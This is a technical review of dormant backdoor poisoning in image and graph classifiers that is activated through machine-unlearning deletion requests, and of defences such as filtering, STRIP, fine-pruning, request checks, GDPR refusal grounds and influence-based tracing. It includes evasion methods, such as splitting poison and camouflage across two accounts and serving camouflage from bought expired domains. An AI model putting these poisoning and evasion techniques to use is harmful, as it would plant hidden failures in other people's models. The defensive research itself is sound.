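A filter that looks for wrong labels would remove the poison from most camouflaged backdoors and keep the correctly labelled camouflage, which is safe. A filter that looks for visible triggers could instead remove the camouflage and leave the poison, activating the backdoor. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the camouflage carries a brighter square than the poison, and camouflage images outnumber poison images on three of the four datasets. SAGE removes images that resemble a verified poison, so it might remove mainly camouflage if the expert verified a camouflage image as tampered with.

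It is hard to predict whether ordinary protection would help or hinder the clean-label attack in *Hidden Poison*. If only a few dozen images in each set have much effect, as with ordinary gradient matching, losing a few of the effective camouflage images could expose the poison. Ordinary protection can also help a dormant attack in other ways. When Di's team added random flips and rotations during training, the complete attack succeeded more often, though the team ran very few trials.

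When an image is flagged, the owner can reduce the risk by removing everything from the account that contributed it. This removes both the poison and the camouflage images if the attacker used only one account. The owner could also train one model on all the data and another on the cleaned data, then investigate inputs on which they disagree. If the attack affects only one unknown target, the disagreement would still be easy to miss.

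### Scanning the trained model

Scans of trained models usually look for signs that a model responds to a trigger. A dormant backdoor shows few of these signs, so Neural Cleanse usually missed the weaker backdoors in the *UBA-Inf* tests. Alam and colleagues also report that *ReVeil* evaded three popular detection methods before the deletion.

Zhao and colleagues tested two other defences on their attack, before and after the owner deleted the camouflage data by gradient ascent. One of them, fine-pruning, removes neurons that respond weakly to clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Before deletion, while the backdoor was dormant, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low during pruning, and accuracy stayed high until they had pruned heavily. After deletion activated the backdoor, ASR stayed high until they had removed many neurons, by which point accuracy had also fallen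 substantially.

They did not report a test of whether pruning the dormant model before deleting the camouflage prevents activation. Early pruning could not prevent it under exact retraining, because the owner trains a new network that does not keep the pruning.

STRIP tests single inputs. It blends an image with $N$ clean images and computes the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the predictions:

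$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{y}p_{n,y}\log p_{n,y}$$

Here $p_{n,y}$ is the probability of class $y$ for the $n$th blend. A strong trigger keeps the prediction fixed despite the blending, so an unusually low $H$ suggests a backdoor.

In the dormant models, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped substantially on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, as expected, because a dormant model treats a triggered image like any other. After activation, they still overlapped on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet-10 the triggered images shifted towards higher entropy. Dormancy can't explain STRIP's failures after activation. A likely cause is the trigger, a faint pattern made for each image, which blending may disrupt. On ImageNet-10, a version of STRIP that also flagged high entropy might have caught some of the triggered images.

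Scanning again after each deletion would help against backdoors with conspicuous triggers, as Zhang and colleagues conceded for their own attack. In principle, the owner could also look for hidden behaviour in advance by running trial deletions. But a contributor with $n$ records can ask to delete any of $2^n-1$ non-empty subsets, which is too many to try. Once a request arrives, the owner knows which subset to test.

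### Checks on the deletion request

The owner can check whether the records named in a deletion request were in the training data and whether the requester supplied them. Zhao and colleagues assume the owner runs both checks and designed their attack to pass them. The checks stop careless or opportunistic attackers, but most camouflage attacks already meet them.

| Measure | Stops | Does not stop |
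|---|---|---|
| Delete only records used in training | Requests that name altered copies or invented images | Camouflage attacks, injected graph nodes, condensed images |
| Delete only the requester's own records | Attacks that withdraw other people's data | The same attacks, since they name only the attacker's data |
| Remove all of a contributor's records together, then retrain | Camouflage attacks from a single account | Attacks split between accounts |
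| Collect requests and retrain in batches | Injected graph nodes, condensed images | Camouflage attacks |

Contributor-wide deletion is the strongest of these measures against camouflage. If one account supplied both the poison $P$ and the camouflage $C$, the forget set becomes $P\cup C$, and exact retraining gives the clean model $A(D)$. Wang and colleagues state that an attacker who faces this rule cannot use their attack on offline reinforcement learning. The rule would also defeat a malicious client in *BadFU*, because that client has to keep its poison in the federation. But the rule is reliable only with exact retraining, because approximate methods often fail to remove poison. An approximate method that erased the camouflage more thoroughly than the poison would help the attacker.

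An attacker can get around the rule with two accounts. The first submits the poison and never requests deletion, while the second submits the camouflage and later asks the owner to delete all of that account's data, as someone closing an account ordinarily would. Limiting how much each account can contribute would force the attacker to open more accounts, especially for attacks such as *ReVeil* that need thousands of images.

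The owner could also search the remaining data for records that resemble the deleted ones. In several of the backdoor attacks, the camouflage and the poison carry the same trigger, so the deleted records give the owner samples of the trigger. Gradient-matched images share no visible pattern, so this search would probably miss them. Nobody appears to have tested either measure against a dormant poison.

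Batching deletion requests makes exact retraining more practical because one training run serves many requests. Exact retraining protects against attacks that depend on errors in an approximate update. It does not prevent camouflage attacks, but batching gives the attacker less control over their timing. If the owner retrains once a month, a request filed two days before an election may come too late, although an attacker who knows the schedule can file earlier.

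### How much harm requests can do by themselves

Even with perfect ownership checks, people can still choose which of their records to withdraw. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) studies how much harm these choices can do when nobody has planted poisoned data. In the paper, requesters are "adaptive" if they can react to earlier updates of the model, and "collective" if they can act on knowledge of the whole training set.

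To see the value of that knowledge, suppose the data contains two groups, each half the population, and the model memorises the right label for each. It makes errors on a group only if all of that group's records are deleted, which forces it to guess. The number of records in each group is random and averages $N/2$, and the requesters may delete $N/2$ records in total.

For large $N$, each group is small enough to delete completely with probability about one half. A collective requester sees both sizes and succeeds if at least one group is small enough, which happens with probability $1-\tfrac14=\tfrac34$. A requester who can't see the sizes has to pick a group blindly and succeeds half the time. Removing a group raises the error rate by $\tfrac14$, so the expected harm is

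$$\frac34\cdot\frac14=\frac{3}{16}\qquad\text{against}\qquad\frac12\cdot\frac14=\frac18$$

Knowing the dataset can therefore make the best attack at least 1.5 times as harmful. In the same simple setting, Cianfarani and Cohen found a case where requesters who don't know the dataset do about 1.06 times as much harm when they can adapt their requests. Under exact retraining, adapting doesn't help an optimal requester who knows the whole dataset, because the final model depends only on which records were deleted.

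They also tested practical strategies on a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. The requesters deleted 9,000 of these in batches of 1,000, and the owner retrained from scratch. Accuracy was 83.2% after random deletions, and 81.6% when the requesters ranked the images once at the start by their estimated contribution to accuracy and deleted the highest-ranked. When the requesters re-ranked the remaining images after every batch, accuracy fell to 62.7%.

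The last result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best possible choice of records. Ranking images once only approximates that choice, and ranking them again improves the approximation. Batching gives limited protection against someone who holds the full dataset, because that person can work out the effect of each deletion privately. It should help more against requesters who need to see the owner's updated models.

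These deletions removed 36% of the training data, far more than most attackers could supply. The accuracy loss also depended on the unlearning method. With SCRUB, an approximate method that trains the new model to imitate the old one except on the forget set, accuracy hardly fell below its starting level, even with adaptive requests. The experiments used only one network and one dataset, and the owner could not replace the deleted data.

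### Can the owner refuse?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a narrower right to deletion than Di and colleagues describe. They write that privacy legislation requires organisations to delete a user's information on request, but Article 17 of the GDPR covers only personal data about the person who asks, and only when one of six grounds applies, such as withdrawn consent or data that the organisation no longer needs. It also has exceptions, including for legal claims and some research. A photograph of a truck is not personal data simply because someone uploaded it, although a record that links the photograph to a named account may be.

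Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets an organisation refuse a request if it can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in Article 57(4), which concerns complaints to regulators. It held that a large number of requests is not enough, and that the regulator must show abusive intent. Under the same reasoning, an owner with proof of poisoning would have a good argument for refusal, but that proof is hard to get while the poison is dormant and the request looks routine.

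A valid erasure request may not extend to the trained model. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators must judge each case by how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model or obtain it through queries. The Board mentions unlearning as a technique developers could consider when people report that a model reproduces their data, but it does not require retraining after every erasure request.

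The UK Information Commissioner's Office takes a similar position in its guidance on AI. It says organisations will seldom have a good reason to keep a person's records in a training set after a valid erasure request, but they need not delete a model trained on those records unless the model contains the data or allows someone to infer it.

Model owners can refuse some deletion requests, but they will rarely have grounds to refuse a well-prepared one. They have more freedom in how they comply. Article 17 of the GDPR does not require an owner to keep training on a contributor's other records, so an owner who has to erase the camouflage can also drop everything else from that account. The GDPR normally allows one month to respond, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests, which leaves time to test the new model before deploying it.

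### Testing and repair after the deletion

The simplest test compares accuracy on held-out data before and after the deletion. It would catch the attacks on graph networks and the deletion of condensed images, which lower accuracy by tens of percentage points. It would miss an attack that makes the model misclassify a single picture, or a backdoor activated by retraining. After gradient ascent, the owner should compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from an ordinary deletion of the same size.

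To test for a backdoor, the owner needs images with the trigger, and for most camouflaged backdoors the deletion request includes them. After the owner retrains without these images, the activated backdoor should make the new model assign many of them to the attacker's class. A clean model would classify them about as accurately as other new images. The owner could therefore run the new model on the forget set before erasing those images, and look for errors concentrated in one class.

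This test is an inference from how the attacks work, and it could miss some of them. The camouflage in *Hidden Poison* does not contain the target picture, so the test would probably show nothing. The margin loss that Zhao and colleagues use to strengthen their camouflage could also hide the backdoor from this test after retraining. The owner should keep the comparison of the two models private, because differences between them can help outsiders reconstruct the deleted data.

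If someone reports a wrong prediction, the owner can try to trace it to the training data. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, use influence functions for this. A plain influence score is unreliable in deep networks, so they measure how the score changes when they alter the misclassified input. Each alteration $g_j$ gives the input $z_{\text{te}}$ a random label and also blurs it, rotates it or changes its colours. For a training image $z_i$, the change is

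$$\Delta_{ij}=\text{Infl}\big(z_i,g_j(z_{\text{te}})\big)-\text{Infl}\big(z_i,z_{\text{te}}\big)$$

The alterations break the link between the input and the poison, so a poison image's score falls nearly every time. A clean image's score usually shows no consistent pattern. The method flags a training image if its score drops below a threshold under almost all the alterations. The owner then retrains without the flagged images.

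The table shows how well it found three kinds of poison on CIFAR-10, with 500 poison images in each case.

| Attack | Poison images found | Poison among flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Patch trigger | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| Frequency trigger | 100% | 13.3% |

After retraining, each attack succeeded less than 5% of the time, and the same was true on CIFAR-100. For gradient matching, the method flagged roughly 2,900 images, of which only about 97 were poison, but removing the flagged images reduced the attack's success to zero. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other four fifths of the poison, the attack still succeeded every time. This agrees with the evidence from EPIC that a small part of the poison causes most of the attack's effect.

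These tests used only ordinary poison. But if the owner has deleted the camouflage by exact retraining, the model is an ordinary poisoned model, so the results should apply fairly directly. They should apply most directly to *Hidden Poison*, which uses the same gradient-matching attack. After approximate unlearning, some of the harm may come from the update itself, and the method might wrongly identify harmless training images as the cause.

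Tracing also has to start from a misclassified test image. On CIFAR-10, tracing from a known poison image in the training set left the attack fully effective. In the moderation example, the owner would therefore have to wait until someone noticed that the politician's picture had passed the filter.

Restoring the model saved before the deletion would stop the harm at once, because the camouflage still influences that model. The restoration can only be temporary if the owner has a duty to remove that influence. A lasting repair is to retrain without the requester's data and without any poison that tracing has found. When the attacker planted only the points that the owner deleted, as in the graph attack, exact retraining without them is enough.

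### Exposure outside the laboratory

None of the works discussed here documents a dormant poison used against a real system or names a deployed service that unlearns individual records on request. Cianfarani and Cohen describe unlearning methods as "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments" and treat requests to remove data from a trained model as a future possibility. In the 2021 Federal Trade Commission case that Di's team cites, a photo app's developer had to delete whole models trained on users' pictures, and deleting a whole model does not activate a poison.

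The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened. The effect of an activated poison would look like a slight drop in model performance after routine retraining, and few owners would connect the drop with an earlier deletion.

An attacker also doesn't need a service that offers unlearning. If the owner erases records from a database and later trains a new model on what remains, the effect is the same as exact unlearning. With some datasets collected from the web, the attacker doesn't need to request deletion either. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of images listed by web address, by buying expired domains. The attacker could serve both poison and camouflage from such pages, then take the camouflage offline. If the owner downloaded the images again before the next training run, only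 the poison would remain. Checks on deletion requests would not catch this, because no one would have made a request.
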